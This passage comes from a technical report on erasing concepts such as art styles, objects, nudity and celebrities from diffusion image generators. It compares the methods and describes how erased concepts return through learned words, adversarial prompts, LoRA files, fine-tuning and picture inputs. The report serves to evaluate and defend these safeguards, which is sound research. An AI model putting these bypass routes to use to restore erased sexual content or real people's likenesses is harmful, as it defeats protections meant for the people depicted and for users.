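Objects were harder to erase. With ESD-u, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6 per cent of pictures, down from 78.2 per cent. When the erased object was a church, it still recognised one in 54.2 per cent, because the training had removed the crosses but left the buildings. Recognition of the other objects fell from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent. A higher $\eta$ removes more of the concept but also harms the model's other output more. For nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83 per cent of cases and cut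 recognition of ordinary objects by 7 per cent, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92 per cent and cut recognition by 34 per cent.

*Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this damage to the empty prompt, which gives the model nothing definite to draw instead, so erasing "nudity" also disturbs "person". The paper's method trains the model towards a matching safe picture, such as the same person with clothes on.

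### UCE: one calculation

Later in 2023, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) rewrites only $W_k$ and $W_v$, the cross-attention matrices that turn words into keys and values. The developer supplies a list $E$ of concepts to erase, each with a replacement, and a list $P$ of concepts to protect. For Van Gogh, the replacement can simply be "art", as in the tests in *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024). UCE then finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

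$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert c_i W - c_i^{*} W^{\text{old}} \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert c_j W - c_j W^{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

$W^{\text{old}}$ is the original matrix, $c_i$ is the embedding of a concept to erase, $c_i^{*}$ is the embedding of its replacement, and $c_j$ is the embedding of a protected concept. The first sum is small when "Van Gogh" produces what "art" used to produce. The second is small when protected concepts produce what they always did. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so the best $W$ has an exact formula:

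$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i^{\top} c_i + \sum_{j \in P} c_j^{\top} c_j\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i^{\top} c_i^{*} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j^{\top} c_j\Big) W^{\text{old}}$$

A toy example with two-number embeddings and a single output shows how erasing one artist can change the output for another. Let "Van Gogh" be (1, 0), let "Monet" be (0.6, 0.8), and let the old weights be 5 and 3. "Van Gogh" then gives 5 and "Monet" gives 5.4. Suppose "art" gives 2, and we want "Van Gogh" to give 2 as well while "Monet" stays at 5.4. The only weights that do this are 2 and 5.25. But a third artist at (0, 1), whom nobody listed for protection, used to give 3 and now gives 5.25.

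Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which leaves more room to change one concept without changing others, so the side effects can be small. *DuMo* (2025) reports that erasing Van Gogh with UCE changed pictures in his style by 0.25 on LPIPS and pictures in other styles by only 0.05. ESD-x changed both more, by 0.40 and 0.26.

Erasing too many concepts damages the model. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase 100 artists out of 1,000, picture quality hardly changed. When they erased 500, quality collapsed and the pictures no longer matched their prompts well.

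### How researchers score an erasure

An erasure should remove the concept when a prompt names it, remove it when a prompt describes it in other words, and leave everything else alone. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, score all three. For "airplane", they count how often a detector finds an airplane after a plain prompt, how often it finds one after paraphrases such as a description of a stealth bomber, and how often it finds other objects when a prompt asks for those. If the three percentages are $a$, $b$ and $p$, the combined score is the harmonic mean

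$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{100-a} + \dfrac{1}{100-b} + \dfrac{1}{p}}$$

which a single bad result pulls down sharply. Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *UnGuide*, report scores of the same form. After UCE erased "airplane", airplanes still appeared for 40.3 per cent of prompts with the word and 49.8 per cent with a synonym, although 98.8 per cent of other objects survived. The combined score is 64.1.

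UCE handles synonyms poorly because it changes what particular words produce. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model with "car" erased still draws jeeps. ESD does somewhat better than a word filter would. In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased paraphrases such as "A famous landmark of Paris" and then asked for the Eiffel Tower by name. It appeared in 38 of 100 pictures on average, down from 79. They took the drop as evidence that ESD responds to meaning, though the tower still appeared about half as often as before.

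What counts as "everything else" is partly a matter of judgment. Someone who erases Van Gogh's style may or may not want to lose Edvard Munch's too.

Published scores are hard to compare. On the I2P prompts, ESD-u cut nudity by 83 per cent in its own paper and by 64 per cent in the UCE paper. The UCE paper also reports that UCE was better than ESD-u at both removing objects and preserving other objects. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) confirms UCE's strong removal but reports that it had the worst preservation of the methods compared.

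### Which methods lead now

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) tested erasure methods on 33 concepts from six perspectives and found that no method was best at everything. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) put twelve methods and nine measures into one toolkit, with a public leaderboard for nudity erasure. They also report large trade-offs between removing a concept and keeping picture quality. Nearly all of the toolkit runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is four years old.

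Some older methods don't work with newer generators. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD as published "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a different kind of scheduler. Methods such as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) are built for the newer designs.

BLOCK has produced the strongest results on large recent models. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and two Infinity models in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. BLOCK replaces the narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network with a substitute that splits the text signal into separate features. The developer then redirects the features for the unwanted concept so that they produce what an empty prompt would.

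UnlearnCanvas, the usual benchmark for styles and objects, failed on these models. Its style classifier recognised only 2 to 6 per cent of the styles in unedited pictures, so any erasure method would have looked nearly perfect. Kumar and colleagues switched to a general vision-language model, which agreed with two human raters on 84 of 89 pictures.

Even the replacement recognised the intended style in only 31.8 per cent of unedited FLUX.1 pictures, so an unedited model would score about 68 per cent for style removal. UCE scored 67.4 per cent, so it had no visible effect on styles in FLUX.1. BLOCK scored 88.6 per cent, a real gain of about 20 percentage points. UCE did work on objects. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 it scored 84.5 per cent for object removal, compared with 68.0 per cent for BLOCK, but it damaged other objects more.

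UCE and BLOCK had similar results on nudity. I2P prompts produced 605 detections with unedited FLUX.1, 173 after UCE and 153 after BLOCK. BLOCK outperformed UCE by a wider margin against Ring-A-Bell, an attack that searches for prompts to bring an erased concept back. The attack succeeded 58 per cent of the time on unedited Stable Diffusion 3.5, 43 per cent after UCE and 25 per cent after BLOCK.

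*Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) has the best reported result for SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. The method retrains only the cross-attention block most closely tied to the concept. Across four concepts, its success rate at removal was 36 percentage points higher than the best rival's. As with BLOCK, the method's developers ran the comparison themselves.

### Erasure as an add-on

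An eraser can also be a separate file. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, leave the base model untouched and attach a tiny adapter, which they call a SemiPermeable Membrane (SPM), to its layers. A layer that used to compute $Wx$ from its input $x$ now computes

$$y = Wx + (v_{\text{reg}}^{\top} x)\, v_{\text{sig}}$$

The list $v_{\text{reg}}$ measures how strongly the unwanted concept is present in the input, and the adapter adds the correction $v_{\text{sig}}$ in proportion. The adapter is about 0.05 per cent of the model's size. Huang and colleagues' Receler instead places a small eraser after each cross-attention layer and trains it towards ESD's target. It also searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the eraser to resist them.

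With this design, the adapter interferes less with other concepts, developers can combine several adapters, and an SPM trained on one model also works on others derived from the same base. *GRACE* (September 2026) still uses adapters on a frozen model.

For a downloadable model, though, an eraser in a separate file protects only the people who choose to load it. Anyone else can run the original. UnGuide trains a LoRA file to erase the concept. To generate an image, it runs the model with and without the file and mixes the two predictions in proportions that depend on the prompt, so a developer who ships UnGuide has to ship the unerased model too.

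As with the safety checker, this weakness doesn't matter when the model runs on the server of an operator who wants the safeguard. For a downloadable model, the developer can merge a plain LoRA eraser into the weights and publish only the result. The eraser is then harder to remove, but it is now an edit to the weights, like ESD, and has to withstand the same tests.

### Blocked or destroyed?

A model that no longer draws a church when asked may have lost the ability, or the word "church" may no longer steer the model toward drawing one. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. Two of the researchers, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, had also worked on ESD and UCE.

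They erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. Besides UCE and the two forms of ESD, they used:

- **Gradient ascent**, which trains the model to get worse at the concept.
- **Task vectors**, which train a copy to draw the concept more often and then move the original weights in the opposite direction.
- **STEREO**, which searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains against them.
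- **RECE**, from Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. It repeatedly calculates which embeddings would still produce the concept and redirects those as well, all in about three seconds.

Lu and colleagues then tried to recover the erased concepts without changing the weights. They searched for adversarial prompts and for a new word embedding that would produce the concept. They also had the unedited model do the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finish the picture. In another test, they added extra noise at every step so that generation could depart from its usual path, and kept the best of several attempts. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. The last column is for unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

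| Method | Plain prompt | Learned word | Adversarial prompt | Finishing a picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
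| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful on plain prompts, the test most developers would run first. With a learned word, UCE's erased concepts came back in 71 per cent of pictures. The unedited model produced the concepts in about 78 per cent of pictures in the picture-finishing test, so UCE had left the ability largely intact and only stopped ordinary prompts from triggering it. The same is true of ESD-x, which makes sense because both methods edit only the layers through which the prompt enters.

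Gradient ascent and STEREO resisted best but also damaged the model most, leaving it able to draw unrelated concepts only about half the time. Some of their resistance may therefore come from the model becoming worse at drawing in general.

A method can also pass one test and fail another. Task vectors held up well against learned words, but when Lu and colleagues covered part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, the model filled in the gap recognisably. With STEREO, erased concepts still appeared in 21 per cent of pictures that the original model had started. Adding extra noise sometimes brought back an erased church after learned words and adversarial prompts had both failed to do so.

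In the picture-finishing and gap-filling tests, the partly finished picture already contains some of the concept, so the erased model may be following visible clues instead of using what it learned in training. But learned words and extra noise, which don't supply such clues, also revived concepts in the UCE and ESD models.

Lu and colleagues also examined what the models generated in place of the concept as the erasure grew stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the models tended to settle on one closely related substitute, as if the prompt still guided them toward the concept but they could no longer generate it. With ESD, the images varied widely, as if the prompt no longer guided the model toward anything in particular. The researchers treat this as supporting evidence only, because avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute.

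None of these tests can prove that a concept is gone, since a different search might still find it. They covered only objects and styles, not nudity or real people, and did not change the model's weights. Users of open-weight models can change the weights by loading a LoRA file or fine-tuning.

### Copies of the original weights

Even perfect erasure changes only the copy that a developer edits. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 is still available to download, so anyone who wants to generate a concept that researchers have erased from it can use the original instead of attacking the edited copy.

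BLOCK replaces a necessary layer of the model instead of adding a part. Kumar and colleagues say this makes it impossible to remove, even for someone with full access to the model, but that is true only if the person has no copy of the original model. The original versions of the models they tested are public, and anyone who has one can run it or put the old layer back.

Erasure can therefore be most effective in a new model, if the developer applies it before the first release and never publishes the unerased weights. Black Forest Labs did its suppression training before release. A new model still has to compete with older unerased ones, as Stability AI's version 2.0 did.

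## LoRA files, learned words and the return of erased concepts

To erase a concept, a developer slightly alters the model's weights before publishing them. Loading a LoRA file alters them again, often in the same matrices. An erased concept can return when someone trains the model on that concept, trains it on other material, or loads an add-on made for the original, unerased model. The evidence is considerably stronger for some of these routes than for others.

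### How a LoRA file changes a model

Many layers of the denoiser multiply their input by a weight matrix $W$. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in $W$. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves $W$ alone and trains two much thinner matrices, $A$ and $B$. To make a picture, the program uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Suppose $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Then $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, so the product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. The maker of the file chooses both the rank $r$, which is a small whole number, and the constant $\alpha$, which scales the change. *TILDE* (2026) describes $\alpha = r$ as standard, which makes the fraction $\alpha/r$ equal to 1.

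A 1,280 by 1,280 matrix holds 1,638,400 numbers. At rank 4, $B$ and $A$ hold 5,120 numbers each, or 10,240 together, which is about 0.6 per cent of the full matrix.

The small size limits what the update can do. At rank 1, it can respond to only one feature of the layer's input, and it adds the same pattern to the output each time, varying only in strength. The SPM eraser has this form, with $v_{\text{reg}}^{\top}$ as $A$ and $v_{\text{sig}}$ as $B$. The same kind of file can therefore suppress or restore a concept, depending on how it is trained.

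A LoRA for a whole image generator has a few million parameters at most, according to *TRACE* (2025), while Stable Diffusion 1.4 has just over a billion. At two bytes per parameter, a LoRA with three million parameters takes up 6 megabytes, about as much as a phone photo, while the full model takes up about 2 gigabytes. People can send a LoRA in a message or keep hundreds on a laptop, and a site can host a huge number of them cheaply.

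Most programs also let the user choose a strength $s$, which multiplies the update. At $s = 0$ the user gets the base model back, and at $s = 0.5$ half the change. Users can stack several files by adding their updates together:

$$W' = W + s_1\Delta_1 + s_2\Delta_2$$

Here $\Delta_1$ might be the update from a watercolour file and $\Delta_2$ the update from a file for a comic character. Both change the same matrices, so they can interfere with each other, and their makers have probably never seen what the two updates produce together.

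A user can also merge a LoRA file into the model by computing $W'$ once and saving it in place of $W$. The merged model is the same size as the base model and runs without any add-on. Someone who downloads it can't tell from the list of files that it contains a LoRA.

It may seem odd that such a small file could undo an erasure, but some erasures are small in the same sense. UCE's formula, which redirects the word for an erased concept to a replacement, can be rewritten as

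$$W = W^{\text{old}} + M^{-1}\sum_{i \in E} c_i^{\top}(c_i^{*} - c_i)\,W^{\text{old}}$$

where $M$ is the first bracket of the formula, before inversion, and the other symbols mean what they did before. Each term in the sum is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank 1. If the developer erased a single embedding, an update of rank 1 in each matrix would be enough to cancel the edit. This doesn't prove that training will find the right update, and ESD, which trains the model to steer away from a concept, has no such neat formula. But the size of a LoRA file is clearly no obstacle.

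### Learned words

Textual inversion, the method of Gal and colleagues, makes an even smaller add-on. The program looks for the embedding $v$ of a made-up word that best helps the frozen model predict the noise in a few pictures of an object or style:

$$v^{*} = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v)) \rVert^2\right]$$

This is the usual training error, except that only $v$ can change. The text table $c(v)$ comes from a prompt containing the new word. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, $v$ is a list of 768 numbers, or about 3 kilobytes.

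An eraser's edits stay in place when someone loads a learned word, but the word may avoid their effect. In the earlier toy example, "Van Gogh" had the embedding (1, 0), and the weights 5 and 3 gave an output of 5. UCE changed the weights to 2 and 5.25, which reduced the output for "Van Gogh" to 2. But a learned word can have an embedding that no ordinary word has, such as (1, 0.57), which gives about 5 with the new weights and so restores the old output.

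In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested seven safeguards for Stable Diffusion 1.4, including ESD and UCE, by searching for a word that would bring back each erased concept. When prompts named an erased object, a classifier recognised it in 10 per cent of pictures, averaged over the seven safeguards. With a learned word, the rate was 58 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the unedited model. For two film stars, the rate rose from 8 to 67 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for the unedited model. Fifty people rated how well pictures matched an erased artist's style, and the average rose from 1.3 to 3.7 out of 5 with learned words.

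Pham and colleagues' conclusion that all seven methods can be fully circumvented is a little too strong. One of the seven, Forget-Me-Not, trains the model to give no attention to the concept's name, and three of the ten objects it erased stayed at or near zero even with a learned word.

A learned word might in principle introduce a concept the model lacked instead of recovering one it still contained. To check, the researchers trained two small models on handwritten digits and left one digit out of the second model's data. Textual inversion worked much worse for the missing digit. It also did worse on things that were probably absent from Stable Diffusion's training data. In most cases, then, the erased models still contained the concept, and the erasure methods had worked more like filters on the prompt. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) supports this, reporting that erased models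 can reproduce pictures of the concept if they start from suitable noise.

### Training on the erased concept

Pham and colleagues assumed that their attacker could not change the weights, because they considered fine-tuning on pictures of the erased concept a trivial way to restore it. Later researchers measured how easily this fine-tuning works.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and with UCE. They then tried to restore each object in two ways: by using DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a model on a few reference pictures, and by reversing ESD's training to move the model towards the concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object, averaged over all ten.

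| Eraser | Before erasure | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

Reversed ESD completely undid ordinary ESD, including its erasure of five painters' styles. Some failures don't show in the averages. UCE had barely erased golf balls, which still appeared in 68.5 per cent of pictures. DreamBooth was supposed to restore them but reduced that figure to 15 per cent.

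Liu and Zhang restored one object, the cassette player, in less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. It was an odd choice for the timing, since even the unedited model drew a recognisable cassette player only 7 per cent of the time. Still, the other objects would have to take far longer to restore for the time to be a serious deterrent.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did the same kind of test with LoRA in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. They erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, froze each erased model, and trained a new LoRA on pictures in his style. They measured the erasure rate, the percentage of pictures in which a classifier did not find the style.

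Li and colleagues' own method, CeFlune, retrains only the layers that respond most distinctively to a concept. Its erasure rate fell from 99 per cent to 6.5 per cent after 50 training steps and to 0 per cent after 100. ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune ended between 1.5 and 18.5 per cent. AdvUnlearn, which trains against prompts that revive the concept, fell from 92 to 72.5 per cent and was the only one of the six methods to keep most of its effect.

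In a different test in the same paper, Li and colleagues attacked nine erasers by changing the prompt, the input picture or the starting noise. CeFlune had the lowest average revival rate, at 24 per cent. A developer who ran only those attacks would have picked CeFlune, even though LoRA training completely undid its erasure.

AdvUnlearn's advantage may come from where the LoRA was attached. Liu and Zhang list AdvUnlearn among the methods that edit the text encoder, and the LoRA files in this experiment changed only the denoiser, so they left its edits untouched. The classifier also counted Van Gogh as present if he was among its top ten predictions. This lenient test makes AdvUnlearn's 72.5 per cent more impressive and the other methods' collapse somewhat less striking.

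None of these experiments proves that the model had kept the concept that returned. Creţu and colleagues taught a model a Pokémon that didn't exist when its training data was collected, so a LoRA can also supply a concept the model never learned. To tell whether an erased model kept a concept, researchers would have to compare it with a model that never learned the concept and see which picks it up faster. The distinction matters to people who design erasers but much less to people worried about misuse, because even a perfect eraser would leave the model able to learn the concept again from pictures.

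### Training on something else

It is more surprising that a concept can return when nobody shows it to the model.

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) erased single concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each edited model on ten other concepts, one after another. For golf balls, the ten included golf clubs, tennis balls, yoga mats and piano keyboards. Stable Diffusion 3 generated 50 training pictures per concept, and the researchers used negative prompts and a classifier to keep golf balls out of them. After all ten rounds, the model edited with the erasure method ESD drew golf balls in 54 per cent of pictures, up from none before the fine-tuning.

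Golf clubs are related to golf balls, so closely associated pictures may partly explain this result. George and colleagues also describe the order of training inconsistently, so it is unclear whether the golf ball returned after training on the closest concepts or the most distant ones.

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call the same effect concept resurgence. They tested seven erasers on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 by fine-tuning the edited models on other items of the same kind as those erased. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. They chose the items at random, rather than picking ones likely to bring back the erased concepts, to imitate an ordinary user.

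The table combines some of the two groups' results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each cell gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept, before and after the extra training. George and colleagues tested the golf ball and nudity, and Suriyakumar and colleagues tested the celebrities. MACE combines a formula like UCE's with LoRA training, and SalUn retrains only the weights that matter most for the concept.

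| Eraser | Golf ball | 100 celebrities | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0 → 54 | 14 → 95 | 24 → 73 |
| SalUn | 0 → 46 | 36 → 94 | not reported |
| MACE | 0 → 15 | 4 → 39 | 16 → 70 |
| Receler | 0 → 4 | not reported | 0 → 61 |
| UCE | 1 → 11 | 0.1 → 0.4 | not reported |

UCE held up well here, although it had done worst of seven methods when Lu and colleagues attacked erased models with learned words. The two results are compatible because UCE redirects a particular name to something more general, such as "a celebrity". Training on pictures of other people should do little to change that redirection, but a learned word gets around it by not using the name. Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that UCE's edit is direct and confined to cross-attention.

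UCE is not reliably robust, however. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) repeated the staged training of George and colleagues. Golf balls appeared in 80 per cent of pictures right after UCE had supposedly erased them, compared with 1 per cent in George and colleagues' results. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that UCE is sensitive to its settings, so a developer can't assume that a published score will hold for their own copy.

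To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified generator with a single weight matrix. The erased concept takes up certain directions in the space of the model's features, and new training pictures push the weights along directions of their own. Unless the two sets of directions are at right angles, part of each push falls on the erased concept. They prove that this part has a size of at least

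$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 for a clean picture to 0 for pure noise. It is unrelated to the $\alpha$ of a LoRA. The overlap $\gamma$ ranges from 0 to 1. If the training pushes in only one direction, at 60 degrees to the erased concept, $\gamma$ is $\cos^2 60° = 0.25$. With $\alpha_t$ at 0.5, the bound is about 0.7. At a right angle, the bound is zero.

They conclude that any overlap at all makes some resurgence inevitable. Their formula does not quite prove this, because they define $\gamma$ as the smallest overlap among the training directions. A single direction that has no overlap with the erased concept therefore reduces the bound to zero, even if the others do overlap with it. They also note that the proof covers only linear models, and real generators are not linear. Their argument is still a convincing account of what probably happens, because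 pictures of different celebrities have a lot in common.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also noticed what they call incidental resurgence, in which a model can draw an erased concept that the user didn't ask for. They erased cars, among other objects, and fine-tuned the model on different objects. When they then asked for an airplane, the model sometimes drew a car. Four of the seven erasers, including UCE, had this problem in at least one test.

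Accidental revival mostly affects people who want the safeguard, because anyone who wants the forbidden material can usually download the unerased original. For example, a publisher of children's colouring books might choose a model with violence erased and fine-tune it on its own line drawings. The staff would check the style of the new pictures but have no reason to ask for violent ones. The software would not warn them that the erasure had weakened, so a customer might be the first to find out.

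How often LoRA files bring back erased concepts is much less certain. Most hobbyists train a LoRA rather than the whole model, and a LoRA changes the model in a more limited way. Suriyakumar and colleagues found no resurgence when they applied LoRA fine-tuning to a model edited with UCE, but UCE had shown little resurgence under full fine-tuning either, so this was an easy case. A more useful test would apply ordinary LoRA files, such as those for a watercolour style or a comic character, to models edited with ESD. Until someone runs that test, the safe course for a company is to repeat the erasure tests after any further training. It can do this only if the developer has published what was erased.

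### Loading an add-on made for the original model

People have made many LoRA files and learned words for public models such as Stable Diffusion 1.x. If these also work on a version with a concept erased, nobody has to train anything to bring that concept back.

None of the experiments above tested this. Li and colleagues trained each LoRA on the erased model it was meant for. Pham and colleagues came closest, but they worked in the opposite direction, finding a word for Van Gogh's style on an erased model and showing that it also worked on the original. That direction is easier because the original still has everything the eraser changed.

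A LoRA may or may not restore a concept that has been erased from a model. If the eraser changed $W$ to $W + D$, adding a LoRA made for the original model gives $W + D + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. The erasure $D$ is still there, so the concept returns only if the LoRA supplies enough of what $D$ removed. A LoRA for a character the original model never saw has to supply nearly everything, so the erasure may hardly affect it. But a LoRA that sharpens the model's existing Van Gogh style may depend on the model's response to his name, which the eraser changed.

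The effect of a learned word is just as hard to predict, because two words that worked equally well on the original model can behave quite differently on the erased one. In the toy model, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.4, 1) both gave 5 before the erasure, but afterwards the first gives 2 and the second gives 6.05.

Some indirect evidence suggests that add-ons made for a model would also work after a concept has been erased from it. IP-Adapters and SPM erasers both work on other models fine-tuned from the same base, and an erased model is also closely related to its original. It therefore seems likely that many LoRA files would restore an erased concept at least partly, but this is an inference. It would be easy to check with a few published files for painters' styles.

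This route also requires an unerased original that people have already made add-ons for. If the developer never published one, add-on makers would have to train on the erased model or hope that a file made for an older, related model still fits. A LoRA fits only if its matrices have the right shapes, so most LoRAs can't be transferred between models with different designs.

### From painters' styles to sexual content

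Much of this research tests erasure on concepts such as Van Gogh's style, churches and golf balls. Sexual content may be a different kind of concept, and developers might be able to erase it more firmly than a style of painting.

If anything, erased styles seem harder to bring back than erased objects. In tests by Aladawi and colleagues, ESD's erasure of golf balls failed after training on 50 pictures of something else, while its erasure of Van Gogh's style lasted until the sixth of ten checkpoints. With ESD-x, the version of ESD that edits only cross-attention, the golf ball came back at the fourth checkpoint and Van Gogh's style did not come back at all. Their explanation is that a style depends on many parts of the network working together, so training has to repair many of them, whereas an object is stored in fewer parts. With only two concepts tested, this is a hypothesis, but it means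 that tests on painters could understate how easily other concepts return.

A learned word can also bring back nudity in models edited to erase it. Pham and colleagues used one to raise the average number of exposed body parts a detector found from 26 to 171. That is a large increase, but comparing 171 with the unedited model's average of 100 is not quite fair, because they added the learned word to every prompt, including many that did not otherwise call for nudity.

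The nudity results from *The Illusion of Unlearning* are more worrying because the training did not target nudity. Nudity still returned in 61 to 73 per cent of pictures with ESD, MACE and Receler, although Receler had allowed none before the training and had kept golf balls out almost entirely. George and colleagues count MACE and Receler as having resisted, because their rule for revival also required pictures to match the prompts nearly as well as the original model's did, and these pictures didn't. But a safeguard has still failed if it lets through badly composed nudity. The figures are uncertain, since poor pictures can confuse a classifier and the test used only 20 prompts.

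A plausible reason nudity returns easily is that it shares features with people, skin, beaches and swimwear, which a developer erasing it wants to keep. Ordinary photographs of people would then overlap with the erased concept in the way Suriyakumar and colleagues describe. Their "unsafe" category doesn't test this because it covers self-harm, hate, violence and harassment. In that category, ESD's rate rose from 55 to 84 per cent, while UCE's barely changed from 65 per cent because UCE had removed so little.

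Nudity is also not the same as sexual content. The detector that Li and colleagues used counts bare feet and armpits as exposed body parts, so some pictures it flags are not sexual. NCII combines a sexual picture with a recognisable person, and these studies measured the two parts separately. Real people did return in tests by George and colleagues, where pictures of one film star rose from 3 to 54 per cent in a model edited with ESD, compared with 68 per cent in the unedited model. If a model regains both parts, it can probably combine them, as Creţu and colleagues found with children and glasses. Researchers cannot test for CSAM directly, so tests with harmless stand-ins will remain the best evidence available.

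The age of the models is a better reason for doubt than the choice of concepts. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that researchers designed and tested most erasure methods on models like Stable Diffusion 1.x. Li and colleagues also applied CeFlune to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, but ran their LoRA experiment only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The newer models have different designs, and their developers may suppress concepts in ways they haven't published. Erasure could be more or less durable in these models. LoRA's basic arithmetic still applies to them, because they also consist largely of weight matrices that a user can add to.

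## Pictures as input: IP-Adapter, image-to-image and ControlNet

A LoRA file changes a model's weights and a learned word changes its prompt, but a user can also give the generator a picture without changing either. A prompt filter checks only text, so it misses a painting supplied in place of the painter's name. Most erasure methods also target words. UCE redirects the name of a concept, and ESD trains the model to steer away from what it would generate for that name. A picture reaches the denoiser by another path, which the developer may not have changed.

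The removed content that a picture can restore depends on how the generator uses it. An IP-Adapter uses the picture as a prompt, image-to-image uses it as the starting point for a new image, and a ControlNet uses only its layout.

### How IP-Adapter reads a picture

Suppose a user wants a new picture in the manner of a certain watercolour of a lighthouse. CLIP's image encoder first summarises the watercolour as a single list of numbers. A small trained network turns that list into four rows, $c_{\text{img}}$, each as wide as a row of the text table. Every cross-attention layer in the denoiser (Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16) then gets a second attention calculation, and the program adds the two results:

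$$Z^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V + \lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V', \qquad K' = c_{\text{img}}W'_k,\quad V' = c_{\text{img}}W'_v$$

The first term is the ordinary text attention. The second uses the same queries $Q$ but has its own trained matrices, $W'_k$ and $W'_v$, which turn the picture's features into keys and values. The user sets the weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the adapter has no effect, and at $\lambda = 1$ with an empty prompt, only the picture guides the output. At values in between, a prompt such as "at night, in snow" can change the scene while the output keeps the watercolour's look.

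Older adapters put the picture's features into the same table as the text. Ye and colleagues argue that this lost much of the detail because the model's existing matrices had only handled text. IP-Adapter learned its separate matrices from about 10 million captioned pictures, on one machine with eight graphics processors, while the base model stayed frozen. In a test with 5,000 photographs, its output scored 0.83 for CLIP similarity to the reference pictures, compared with 0.81 for a version of Stable Diffusion with 870 million retrained parameters and 0.74 for the best older adapter. A finer version of IP-Adapter uses 16 rows drawn from different parts of the picture and also copies more of the picture's layout.

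The file works on other models fine-tuned from the same base, and the user supplies the specific content when using it.

### Which erasures leave the picture's path open

Researchers have hardly tested erased models with an IP-Adapter attached, but the formula allows some predictions. UCE edits only $W_k$ and $W_v$, which appear in the first term, so it should leave the second term's matrices unchanged. In the earlier toy example, UCE cut the output for "Van Gogh" from 5 to 2. If one of his paintings adds 3 through the image term before the edit, it still adds 3 afterward. The prediction is slightly less clear for ESD-x, which trains the cross-attention layers as a whole, because any change to the queries would affect both terms.

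Edits to the text encoder, such as AdvUnlearn's, should have no effect on a picture that goes through a separate image encoder. The same is probably true of BLOCK, which replaces the layer between the text encoder and the image network.

ESD-u should hold up better because it changes layers outside cross-attention, and those layers process the combined output of the two terms. Receler's small erasers come after the cross-attention layers, so they might also act on the picture's contribution, depending on where the program adds it. These are inferences from the designs. The most direct evidence is about ESD-u and comes from a study of a different danger.

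### Altered pictures and innocent users

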